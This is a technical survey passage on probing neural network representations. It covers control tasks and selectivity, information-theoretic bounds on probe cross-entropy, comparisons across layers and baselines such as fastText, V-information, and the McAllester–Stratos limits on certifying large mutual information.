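A year earlier, Hewitt and Liang had argued against judging probes by performance alone. They pointed out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in its input. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas Alain and Bengio had compared them to thermometers.

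Their test with random tags is an example of what they call a control task. A control task has the same inputs and the same possible outputs as the real task, and two further properties:

- **Structure:** the output for a word depends only on which word it is, never on the sentence.
- **Randomness:** each word in the vocabulary gets its output independently at random.

For the part-of-speech control task, Hewitt and Liang drew each word's tag at random from the 45 tags of their treebank, in proportion to how often each tag occurs. Their second control task was for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically. They randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

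The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe scores each pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a matrix and then by the other word's vector. Each MLP has one hidden layer.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
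| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

For part of speech, a researcher can make a probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and on the random ones by 12.2. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes of the usual size had far more capacity than they needed. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not improve selectivity. Other methods worked only at particular settings, which a researcher has to find by trial and error. Voita and Titov offer their code length as an alternative, which separates real tags from random ones without such tuning.

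For dependency edges, the two criteria conflict. The MLP finds 3.3 percentage points more of the correct edges than the bilinear probe, but its selectivity is negative. Hewitt and Liang inferred that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo, and accepted that a researcher might choose an MLP in such cases and tune it for selectivity.

Selectivity also changed their ranking of ELMo's layers. A linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut for predicting the tag. Word identity does predict the tag well. From fastText vectors, which identify the word but contain nothing about its sentence, Pimentel and colleagues obtained an estimate of 3.22 of the 3.61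 bits for English tags.

### Criticisms of control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs baselines but objected to this one. Structure removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a linguistic problem, since "love" has the same tag in every sentence of the control task. Combined with randomness, this leaves a task that hardly resembles language. Its best solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag seen in training for a known word and the most frequent tag for a new one. The table's accuracy is

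$$1 - (\text{share of new words}) \times (\text{error rate of always guessing the most frequent tag})$$

A criterion that rewards low accuracy on this task therefore rewards probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, because knowing a language includes knowing thousands of individual words.

Pimentel and colleagues also reinterpreted two of the cases that Hewitt and Liang had offered as evidence against unselective probes. In the first, MLPs often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, a mistake that linear probes made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP had combined signs of a plural with signs of a proper noun, which ELMo itself might not do. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the solution is an even better probe, because more accurate probes misread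 the representation less often overall. The probe bound supports this reply, at least as a claim about information. If a combination of features is misleading, it raises the loss on new words and so lowers the bound. Any combination that lowers that loss uses a regularity in the population, whether or not the network uses it too.

In the second case, Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network as a baseline. With MLP probes, the second layer was slightly less accurate than the baseline (97.0% against 97.1%) but much more selective. Judged by accuracy alone, the layer would seem to have learned nothing about part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a reason to try a more complex probe. But a more complex probe might also improve the result for the untrained network, and if both networks preserve the sentence, their true mutual information with the tag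 is the same. Hewitt and Liang were interested in a separate question, namely how easily a probe could extract the tag from each network.

Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as the standard way to put a probe's accuracy in context, and takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Newer studies design the control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Apart from chance, the shuffled labels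 are related to the states only through position, so a probe that does better on the real labels must be using more than position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels. The average gain in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) rejects control tasks for studying how language models count the letters in a word. It argues that control tasks only guard against the probe memorising which labels go with which words, and it prevents this directly by testing the probe on words it was not trained on. With this split, the probe bound applies to the population of test words, so H(T) must be estimated for that population too.

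### Two reasons for a low cross-entropy

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task. They rearranged the identity behind the probe bound:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid r)\big)\big]$$

Because the entropy of the labels is fixed, a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from a probe whose probabilities are close to the true ones. Zhu and Rudzicz matched these to the two possibilities that Hewitt and Liang had described, and concluded that cross-entropy alone is not enough for choosing a probe.

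The identity is correct, but the conclusion does not follow when all the candidates read the same representation. I(T;R) is then the same for every probe, so any difference in cross-entropy is a difference in divergence. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy therefore also has the lowest divergence, which is Zhu and Rudzicz's own criterion for a good probe. A better fit cannot push the bound above I(T;R), because the divergence is never negative. If the vectors were pure noise, the best possible probe would always output the label frequencies, and its bound would be zero even if its parameters encoded a lot of grammar.

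A probe stores facts about the task, such as that "the" is a determiner, but it can use this fact only when the vector shows that the word is "the". In terms of mutual information, learning the fact is part of reading the vector. Pimentel and colleagues therefore called the choice between saying that the representation encodes the property and saying that the probe learns the task a false dichotomy.

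The second explanation matters when the representation changes as well, because how well each probe fits can then alter the ranking. In the earlier examples, a calibrated probe on the binary feature gives a bound of 0.531 bits. The three-valued feature carries more information, 0.8 bits. But if its probe treats "unknown" like the value that indicates label 1 and always gives its prediction 99%, the bound is only 0.323 bits, the same as for the binary feature at 99% confidence. Both bounds are valid, but they rank the less informative feature higher. A better probe on the three-valued feature would reverse the ranking without any change to the features.

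### Selectivity measured in bits

Zhu and Rudzicz then applied the identity to selectivity, using cross-entropy in place of accuracy. Let C be the control label. The loss on the control task minus the loss on the real task is

$$\big[H(C) - H(T)\big] + I(T;R) - I(C;R) + \big[\text{gap}_C - \text{gap}_T\big]$$

Zhu and Rudzicz assumed that random labels are independent of the representation, which makes I(C;R) zero. The probe's cross-entropy on random labels minus its cross-entropy on the real labels then equals the mutual information plus a constant and the difference between two gaps. Pimentel and colleagues instead use information gain, which compares the representation with a reduced version of itself and has an error of a similar form. Zhu and Rudzicz therefore call the two criteria equivalent, provided the randomisation is perfect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) repeats the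 result with the same condition.

The control tasks that Hewitt and Liang designed do not meet this condition. They draw each word's random tag once and use it in both training and test data, so any vector that identifies the word also determines its control label. In that case I(C;R) equals H(C), and the expression reduces to

$$\text{gap}_C - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A perfect probe has no gap on the control task, so its selectivity in bits would be zero or negative. Selectivity is positive only when the probe fails to learn the random tags and its gap on them exceeds its whole loss on the real tags. This is consistent with the objection that selectivity rewards probes that memorise poorly.

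*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questioned the assumption that random labels cannot be present in a representation, so only the probe could have learned them. Its probe, which gets its answers by prompting the language model itself, unexpectedly reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but another test in the paper supported the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to that assumption.

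### Ten thousand configurations

Zhu and Rudzicz also tested whether the two criteria pick the same probes. They trained MLPs on multilingual BERT to predict part of speech in English, French and Spanish. They tried more than 10,000 configurations, varying the network size, learning rate, limit on training steps and penalty on large weights, and averaged each configuration's results over four random seeds. For each language, they ranked the configurations by selectivity (in accuracy) and by information gain (in cross-entropy), then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

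| Language | Selectivity and gain | Selectivity, accuracy and cross-entropy versions | Gain, accuracy and cross-entropy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The correlations in all three columns are weak, although Zhu and Rudzicz describe the two criteria as agreeing highly. They say this because the first column is on a par with the other two, which they regard as very strong baselines. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.16 means that the criteria agree on which of two random configurations is better about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.09, they agree about 53% of the time. With thousands of configurations, such correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but a researcher who picked a probe by one criterion could not expect it to rank well by the other.

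The low baselines show that accuracy and cross-entropy can disagree even when the control is the same. Differences in calibration may explain part of this. The two measures can agree much more closely when the probe's design stays fixed and the representation varies. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed a small set of vision-language models, whose scores on a visual benchmark had a correlation of 0.98 with probe accuracy and −0.96 with probe cross-entropy. The correlation with the information estimate was only 0.58, because the paper set negative estimates to zero, which left several models tied.

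The experiment also does little to test the theoretical result. The proof concerns selectivity and gain when both use cross-entropy, and none of the three correlations is between those two measures.

The two criteria agreed on some practical advice from the sweep. Stopping before 24,000 training steps could harm a probe, a small penalty on large weights helped, and networks with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than larger networks or linear probes. The last finding supports searching over sizes, as Pimentel and colleagues did, more than generally preferring big or simple probes.

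### Locating information in single dimensions

The tightness of the bound can also be used to judge probes built for intrinsic probing, which means finding which dimensions of a representation carry a property. An exhaustive search over BERT's 768 dimensions would need a probe for each of 2^768 subsets. Adding the most helpful dimension one at a time requires fewer probes, but finding 50 dimensions would still take 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175.

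Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, trained a single probe that works on any subset. It treats the subset C as a hidden variable, with all subsets equally likely in advance. Training should maximise the probability of the correct label averaged over all subsets, but that sum has far too many terms. They maximised a lower bound on its logarithm instead, which again follows from Jensen's inequality:

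$$\log \sum_{C} p(C)\,q(t \mid r_C) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{C \sim \phi}\big[\log p(C)\,q(t \mid r_C)\big] + H(\phi)$$

Here r_C is the representation with every dimension outside C set to zero, and φ is a distribution over subsets that the method learns along with the probe. Estimating the right-hand side takes only a few random subsets at a time, and the experiments used five. One version of the method, Poisson sampling, includes or excludes each dimension independently. The other, conditional Poisson sampling, first draws a size, with all sizes equally likely, and then a subset of that size.

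Stańczak and colleagues treated the probe with the highest information estimate on held-out data as the best. They compared probes on 29 combinations of language and grammatical property, such as Polish tense, using 768-dimensional vectors from multilingual BERT. For each size below 768, the table gives the average estimate over 100 random subsets of the dimensions, as a fraction of H(T). The linear probe was trained on all 768 dimensions. The Gaussian probe assumes that the vectors for each label follow a Gaussian distribution and computes its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

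| Dimensions | Conditional Poisson | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 0.31 | −0.06 | −3.97 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.24 | −61.70 |
| 768 | 0.71 | 0.78 | −1,067 |

At 250 dimensions, the Gaussian probe was right 88% of the time and the conditional Poisson probe 86%, yet the Gaussian probe's average loss was more than 60 times the label's entropy. Stańczak and colleagues attribute the high loss to poor calibration. They also note that adding a dimension can never reduce mutual information, so if the estimates fall as dimensions are added, the probe must be the cause. By the same reasoning, a lower bound for 10 dimensions is valid for any larger set that includes them.

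More flexible probes gave tighter bounds here too. The average estimate on six of the properties at 100 dimensions rose from 0.35 to 0.43 when an MLP with one hidden layer replaced the linear classifier inside the conditional Poisson probe. Adding a second hidden layer raised it only to 0.44.

On the same six properties, a linear probe retrained for every subset reached 0.52 at 100 dimensions, while the probe shared across all subsets reached 0.35. This gap matters when the estimates are used to infer where a network stores a property. Stańczak and colleagues found that estimates for grammatical gender rose more slowly with the number of dimensions in Russian and Polish than in Arabic and Portuguese, and inferred that the information is more dispersed in Russian and Polish. But a slow rise could also mean that the shared probe fits small subsets badly in those languages. They acknowledge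 a mismatch between scoring probes by their estimates and the aim of locating a property in the network.

### What a perfect probe would measure

The best-probe argument has a cost that Pimentel and colleagues themselves pointed out. If no two combinations of sentence and position produce exactly the same BERT vector, the vector determines both. A perfect probe could then recover the sentence and tag the word as well as anyone could from the text, so

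$$I(T;R) = I(T;\,\text{sentence and position})$$

If different sentences always get different vectors, a sentence and its representation can each be computed from the other, so by the data-processing inequality they contain the same information about a linguistic property. The assumption is mild because there are countably many sentences and a continuous space of vectors, although it ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer. It can hold for an untrained network as well as for BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would provide insights about language but none about the representation.

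Hewitt and Liang had started from the same property of lossless representations and responded by limiting the probe. Pimentel and colleagues instead kept mutual information as the target and questioned whether probing for it is worthwhile. They recommended studying how easily a probe can extract the information. They warned that the number of layers is a poor measure of ease, since an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it has enough units.

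Preferring the probe with the lowest cross-entropy ignores how a representation arranges its information. Suppose one representation consists of two independent fair bits, and the label is 1 when they differ. A second representation has a single coordinate that equals the label. Both contain 1 bit of information about the label, and a good MLP probe would show this for both. A linear probe can predict the label from the second representation, but on the first it can do no better than give each label 50%, so its bound is zero. This failure reveals how the first representation arranges the information, but the rule discards the linear probe's result because the MLP has lower cross-entropy.

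V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, reflects this difference because it counts only the information that a family of probes, fixed in advance, can extract. For linear probes, it is 0 bits for the pair of bits and 1 bit for the single coordinate. For the family of all possible probes, it equals the mutual information, which is 1 bit for both.

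## Comparing two representations by subtracting bounds

Many probing studies compare two representations, such as two layers of a network, or a trained network and a simple baseline. They usually compute a probe bound for each and subtract one from the other. Even when both bounds are valid, their difference can have the opposite sign from the true difference in mutual information.

### The error in a difference

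Let R₁ and R₂ be two representations of the same examples, with probes q₁ and q₂. The label's entropy appears in both bounds and cancels, which leaves the difference between the cross-entropies. Each cross-entropy is a conditional entropy plus a gap, so

$$H_{q_1}(T \mid R_1) - H_{q_2}(T \mid R_2) = \big[I(T;R_2) - I(T;R_1)\big] + \big[\text{gap}_1 - \text{gap}_2\big]$$

The error in the difference between two bounds is one bound's gap from the true mutual information minus the other's. The difference can therefore be too high or too low, even though a single probe bound is never too high.

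Suppose a number x is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the label is "yes" for 2 and 3 and "no" for 1 and 4. A network's first layer outputs x. Its second layer outputs 1 if x is 2, and 0 otherwise.

| Representation | Mutual information (bits) | Bound from the best linear probe (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer: x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second layer: whether x is 2 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 |

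The first layer determines the label, but a linear probe's score for "yes" can only rise or fall steadily with x, and the "yes" values lie in the middle, so the best linear probe gives both labels 50%. The second layer no longer distinguishes 3 from 1 and 4. When its output is 0, which happens three quarters of the time, "yes" has a probability of one third and 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the label remain. A linear probe can extract all the information that is left. Subtracting the bounds therefore suggests that the second layer has 0.311 bits more information about the label than the first, when it has 0.689 bits less. Using an MLP as the probe would correct the ranking, but more data would not, because both probes are already the best linear ones.

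Better probes narrow the range of possible differences without settling the sign. Each conditional entropy lies between zero and the probe's cross-entropy, so

$$-H_{q_2}(T \mid R_2) \;\le\; I(T;R_2) - I(T;R_1) \;\le\; H_{q_1}(T \mid R_1)$$

This interval always contains zero. To say which representation has more information, a researcher needs to know something besides the two losses, for example that one representation is a function of the other.

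### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues built their comparison on such a case. A control function c computes a reduced version of the representation from R alone. The gain is the information that this reduction removes:

$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,c) = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

The gain is never negative, by the data-processing inequality. It equals the conditional mutual information I(T;R | c(R)), which is the information about T that R carries beyond c(R).

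Their control functions remove the context from a word's BERT vector. In theory, c identifies the word from its vector and replaces the vector with a fixed one for that word. In practice, a researcher already knows the word and looks up the fixed vector directly. The fixed vector can come from fastText, or it can be a one-hot vector, which identifies only the word. The gain measures how much the rest of the sentence contributes to predicting the tag.

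The estimated gain is the control probe's cross-entropy minus the cross-entropy of the probe on R. Writing it as Ĝ, Pimentel and colleagues prove that

$$\hat{\mathcal{G}} - \text{gap}_{c(R)} \;\le\; \mathcal{G} \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{G}} + \text{gap}_{R}$$

The losses alone are not enough to compute these limits, because the gap between each probe's loss and the conditional entropy is a divergence from the unknown true distribution. The limits do explain why both probes need careful training. The lower limit is H(T | c(R)) minus the BERT probe's loss, so a better BERT probe raises it. The upper limit is the control probe's loss minus H(T | R), so a better control probe lowers it. A poorly trained control probe has a higher loss, which inflates the estimated gain.

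A looser upper limit is easy to compute. Since H(T | R) is at least zero, the gain cannot exceed the control probe's cross-entropy.

### BERT and fastText in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For dependency labels, they gave the probe the vectors of both the word and the word it depends on. The figures in the table are in bits, except the percentages, which are shares of the label's entropy. Both gains are relative to fastText.

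| Language | Tags: BERT loss | Tags: fastText loss | Tags: one-hot loss | Tags: gain | Dependency labels: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.03 | 0.36 (8.6%) |
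| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | −0.00 | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.30 (8.0%) |

For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five languages. For dependency labels, which depend more on context, the estimated gain was positive in every language tested.

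Since the true gain cannot be negative, the negative estimates must come from sampling error or from a larger gap for the BERT probe. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation for Turkish. With 10,023 independent test words, the difference between even two unrelated losses with standard deviations of 1.5 bits would have a standard error of only 0.021 bits. The control function is hard to learn from limited data because the BERT probe has to identify a word from vectors that change with every sentence, whereas the fastText probe always receives the same vector for the same word.

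The positive gains contain errors of the same kind, but these can't be seen in the results. In Tamil, for example, BERT's estimated gain is −0.11 bits over fastText and +0.99 over one-hot vectors. FastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word in principle, so the true gain over each should be the same. The 1.1-bit difference comes mostly from words that never occur in the 6,329 words of training data. A probe on one-hot vectors can only guess the tags of these words, whereas fastText gives similar vectors to related words.

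Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than the fastText baseline, but this limit does not follow from their figures. The English fastText probe had a loss of 1.00 bits on dependency labels, so the true gain could be as high as 1.00 bits, or 22% of the label's entropy. The 12% is how much more information these probes extracted from BERT than from fastText.

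For English parts of speech, they also estimated H(T | word) by counting how often each word has each tag, and got 0.26 bits. Subtracting the BERT probe's loss gives a positive lower limit on the gain, 0.26 − 0.23 = 0.03 bits, and the fastText loss gives an upper limit of 0.39 bits. They warn that such counts underestimate entropy, but an underestimate only makes the lower limit smaller, so it remains valid. However, this lower limit is only about as large as the sampling error. In the other ten languages, the same subtraction gives a negative number, so it does not show that context helps.

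### Layer curves

A layer curve plots the probe estimate against depth. The information that whole layers hold about the label can only stay level or fall with depth, as *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) derives from the data-processing inequality. Researchers often interpret a peak in the curve as the place where the network holds the most information about the label, but every earlier layer holds at least as much.

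In a language model, the true mutual information with the label probably stays level across layers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives a proof that different prompts produce different last-token states, even after training. Every layer then contains as much information about the label as the prompt does. Apart from rounding and sampling error, any rise or fall in a curve for whole layers comes from changes in the gap between the probe's bound and the true mutual information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

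Choi and colleagues studied layer curves in XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model. They cut single words and phonemes (speech sounds) out of recordings in six languages, averaged each layer's vectors over each word or phoneme, and trained linear probes to identify 76 words or 99 phonemes. The estimate for words peaked in the middle layers.

Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned all the layers above the probed one, making them part of the probe. This gave higher estimates than the linear probe at every layer. The information about words was therefore already present before the peak, in a form that a linear probe could not fully use. The fine-tuned estimate fell steeply near the top of the network, where few layers remain to fine-tune. An MLP probe keeps the same size at every depth, so it is a better check on the later layers. They tried one at five depths, and its estimates lay between those of the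 linear probe and fine-tuning. They concluded that the later layers retain word information in a nonlinear form.

The shape of the linear curve also depended on the task. It had no peak in the middle for phonemes, and the peak for words shrank when Choi and colleagues made the task easier by keeping only the more frequent words. The fine-tuned estimates, as a share of the label's entropy, stayed roughly the same.

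Averaging over time weakens the argument from the data-processing inequality. A layer's average vector does not determine the next layer's average, because the network computes the next layer from all the time steps. The true information in the averages could therefore rise with depth. If the fine-tuned layers received the whole sequence, as transformer layers normally do, the fine-tuned probes also had a richer input than the linear ones, so greater flexibility alone does not explain their higher estimates.

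When the inequality does apply, a valid bound for a later layer is also valid for every earlier one. A researcher can therefore improve the curve by giving each layer the highest bound from that layer or any later one, using the validation set to choose it. In the example with x, this raises the first layer's bound from 0 to 0.311 bits.

### The margin theorem

Choi and colleagues suggest that the margin between classes explains why a linear probe does better on some layers than on others. Their theorem assumes a balanced binary label and a linear function f(r) = w·r + b that is above 0 for every example of one class and below −d for every example of the other. A linear probe can then come within e^(−d) nats of the true mutual information, which is 1 bit.

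Their proof uses a different estimator and applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction at one step, but for cross-entropy the result is easy to confirm. Let the probe give the first class a score of f(r) and the second a score of −f(r) − d. The correct class then always scores more than d above the other, so the loss on every example satisfies

$$\text{loss} \;<\; \ln\big(1 + e^{-d}\big) \;<\; e^{-d} \text{ nats}$$

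With d = 5, the error is below 0.0067 nats, or about 0.01 bits.

The margin d is in units of the probe's score, so doubling w and b doubles it. With large enough weights, a linear probe can get arbitrarily close to 1 bit on any two classes with some space between them. The distance between the classes matters only when something limits the weights, such as a penalty or early stopping. If the classes are 1 unit apart in one layer and 0.1 units apart in another, the probe on the second layer needs weights ten times as large for the same d. Under the same penalty, the second layer's estimate will usually be lower, although both layers contain exactly 1 bit.

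V-information treats this kind of difference as the quantity to measure. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) compares layers by the V-information available to linear classifiers rather than by accuracy, which depends partly on how well the probe fits. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) plots the negative of the conditional V-entropy, which is the lowest loss that the chosen family of probes can reach. The label's entropy is the same at every layer, so a plot of V-information would have the same shape. The 2025 paper notes that computation can create V-information, so the curve can rise across layers. A rise means that later layers make the label easier for that family to predict.

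### What makes a comparison defensible

Subtracting the bounds gives the true difference in mutual information when the two gaps are equal, and Zhu and Rudzicz note that the error is small when the probes fit about equally well. Researchers cannot directly verify that the gaps are close, but good experimental design can remove the most obvious reasons for them to differ.

The probe search should try the same number of configurations and seeds for each representation and choose the best probe for each separately. Using one fixed configuration for both may favour the representation it was designed for.

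Equal search effort does not guarantee equal gaps, especially when the representations differ in width. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared probes selected by a search with the network's own decoder, which belonged to the same class of probes. The decoder had the better validation score in all 80 models of one group, so the search had missed a better probe. The average shortfall grew from 0.022 with 100 dimensions to 0.072 with 400. Researchers can test their search in the same way whenever they know a good solution in advance.

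A comparison also needs several training set sizes, because learning curves can cross. If the difference between two losses keeps changing as data are added, the probes have not yet reached their limits. The error bar should be for the paired difference in loss, not for each loss separately. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports such differences for models that make predictions from tables. Over 72 tasks, the loss of an MLP probe with 64 hidden units fell by 0.279 across the full depth of one model, with a 95% interval from 0.144 to 0.462. In one phase of the network, accuracy changed by only 0.45 percentage points, and the interval included zero.

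When the question is what one representation adds to another, a better design gives the probe both at once. *Conditional probing* (2021) compares a probe on the baseline B with a probe on B and R together:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

Separate probes penalise a deep layer for making word identity harder to extract, even if the layer adds useful context. A probe given both the layer and the baseline can ignore the layer, so the best probe on both inputs never does worse than the best probe on the baseline, although a probe trained on limited data can. In Turkish, for example, a probe with both vectors could ignore BERT and still match the fastText loss of 0.23 bits. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used this method and found that deeper layers added more to the word embeddings than separate comparisons had suggested.

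Even a careful comparison supports claims only about the probes it used. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes on each layer of a language model to predict how much text it would still write. Most of the drop in error came in the middle third of the network, whereas earlier work had found layers 8 to 15 most informative. The paper concludes that the location depends on the set-up, since it tested one model with a linear readout. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reconstructs a network's input with a linear decoder and then with progressively larger ones, each starting from the linear solution. It shows how much each increase in size improves the reconstruction, and describes these results as relative to the decoder, not as estimates of mutual information.

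Recent studies of large language models report layer-by-layer curves in log loss or accuracy more often than in bits of information. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures log loss at every layer of 12 models to choose a layer for each data set. It uses these losses only for that choice and keeps a separate test set, which avoids reporting the lowest of many losses as a finding.

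In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) report estimates in bits for audio-language models that answer questions about speech. They trained linear probes to detect emotion, or whether a speaker was asking a question or making a statement. The estimates were 1.49–1.75 bits out of a possible 2 for the emotion contrasts that the models represented well, and 0.23–0.41 bits out of a possible 1 for questions versus statements. They conclude that intonation is less decodable than emotion.

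The study meets several of the standards above. The estimates come from held-out clips and have bootstrap confidence intervals, and probes trained on shuffled labels gave estimates of about zero. Peng and Nuchged present the results as V-information for linear probes. They also chose the layer using a different measure, the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate state. But they report bits at only one layer per model and task, so the figures cannot show how the information available to a linear probe changes with depth.

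The comparison between emotion and intonation is less reliable because the data sets differ greatly in size. The intonation corpus has 430 clips, while the two main emotion corpora have 4,348 and 10,073. The hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so with this few intonation clips, some of the difference between the bounds may be the probe's own error. Training the emotion probe on only a few hundred clips would show how much.

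The low intonation estimates are compatible with the logit lens results, though Peng and Nuchged also see a conflict between them. The lens ranked a random question above a random statement 81–83% of the time. If the lens scores for questions and statements follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, a ranking accuracy of 82% corresponds to only about 0.25 bits.

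## Limits on measuring large mutual information

The labels considered so far have few possible values, such as 16 tags or 100 settings. A researcher may also want to know how much information a representation preserves about a sentence, a parse tree or a whole document. The mutual information can then be hundreds of bits, and the researcher can't certify a lower bound that large from a sample of realistic size without already knowing something about the distribution.

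### A ceiling for every method

McAllester and Stratos prove this for all methods at once. Let B be any rule that turns N independent pairs of label and representation into a number. Suppose that, whatever the distribution of the pairs, B is no larger than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Such a rule is a distribution-free high-confidence lower bound. Their theorem is that for N ≥ 50, and for any distribution, with probability at least 0.96

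$$B \;\le\; 2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the sample size, so even if the true mutual information is 1,000 bits, a valid rule will almost always give a number below this ceiling.

With N examples, the ceiling on the certified value is 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. For the 24,958 examples in the English test set, it is 36.4 bits. Doubling the number of examples raises the ceiling by only 2 bits, so certifying 100 bits would take about 92 trillion examples.

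The ceiling doesn't matter for part of speech, because 16 tags have an entropy of at most 4 bits and the ceiling is 18.5 bits even with N = 50, enough for a label with 370,000 equally likely values. It does matter for text. The language models that McAllester and Stratos trained had losses of about 118 bits per sentence and 1,633 bits per news article, which overestimate the entropy but show its rough scale. For parses, whether the ceiling matters depends on the label. In a 20-word sentence, the word that a given word depends on carries at most 4.3 bits, but the whole dependency tree is one of 20¹⁹ possibilities and can carry up to 82 bits.

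### Samples without repeats

Mutual information cannot exceed the label's entropy, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. McAllester and Stratos therefore prove their result by showing that samples reveal little about a large entropy.

Suppose that all 24,958 labels in a sample are different. They could come from 2³⁰⁰ equally likely values, which would make the entropy 300 bits. They could also come from only 62 billion equally likely values (100N², where N is the sample size), which would make the entropy 35.9 bits. The probability of any repeat among N draws from M equally likely values is about N²/(2M), or 0.5% for the smaller set, so that set would almost always produce a sample without repeats too. A rule that uses only the number of repeats has the same input in both cases. Its result has to stay below 35.9 bits for the smaller set, so it also stays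 below that for the larger one.

The entropy theorem extends this to any label distribution. It concerns rules that use only the counts in the sample, meaning how many labels occur once, how many occur twice, and so on. If such a rule is a valid lower bound on entropy with probability 1 − δ, then for N ≥ 50 and any k ≥ 2, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k

$$B \;\le\; \ln\big(2kN^2\big)$$

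To prove it, take a distribution with more than 2kN² values and sort them from most to least likely. Keep the first kN² values and replace the rest, called the tail, with kN² values that share the tail's total probability equally. The new distribution has 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). In both distributions, every tail value has a probability of at most 1/(kN²).

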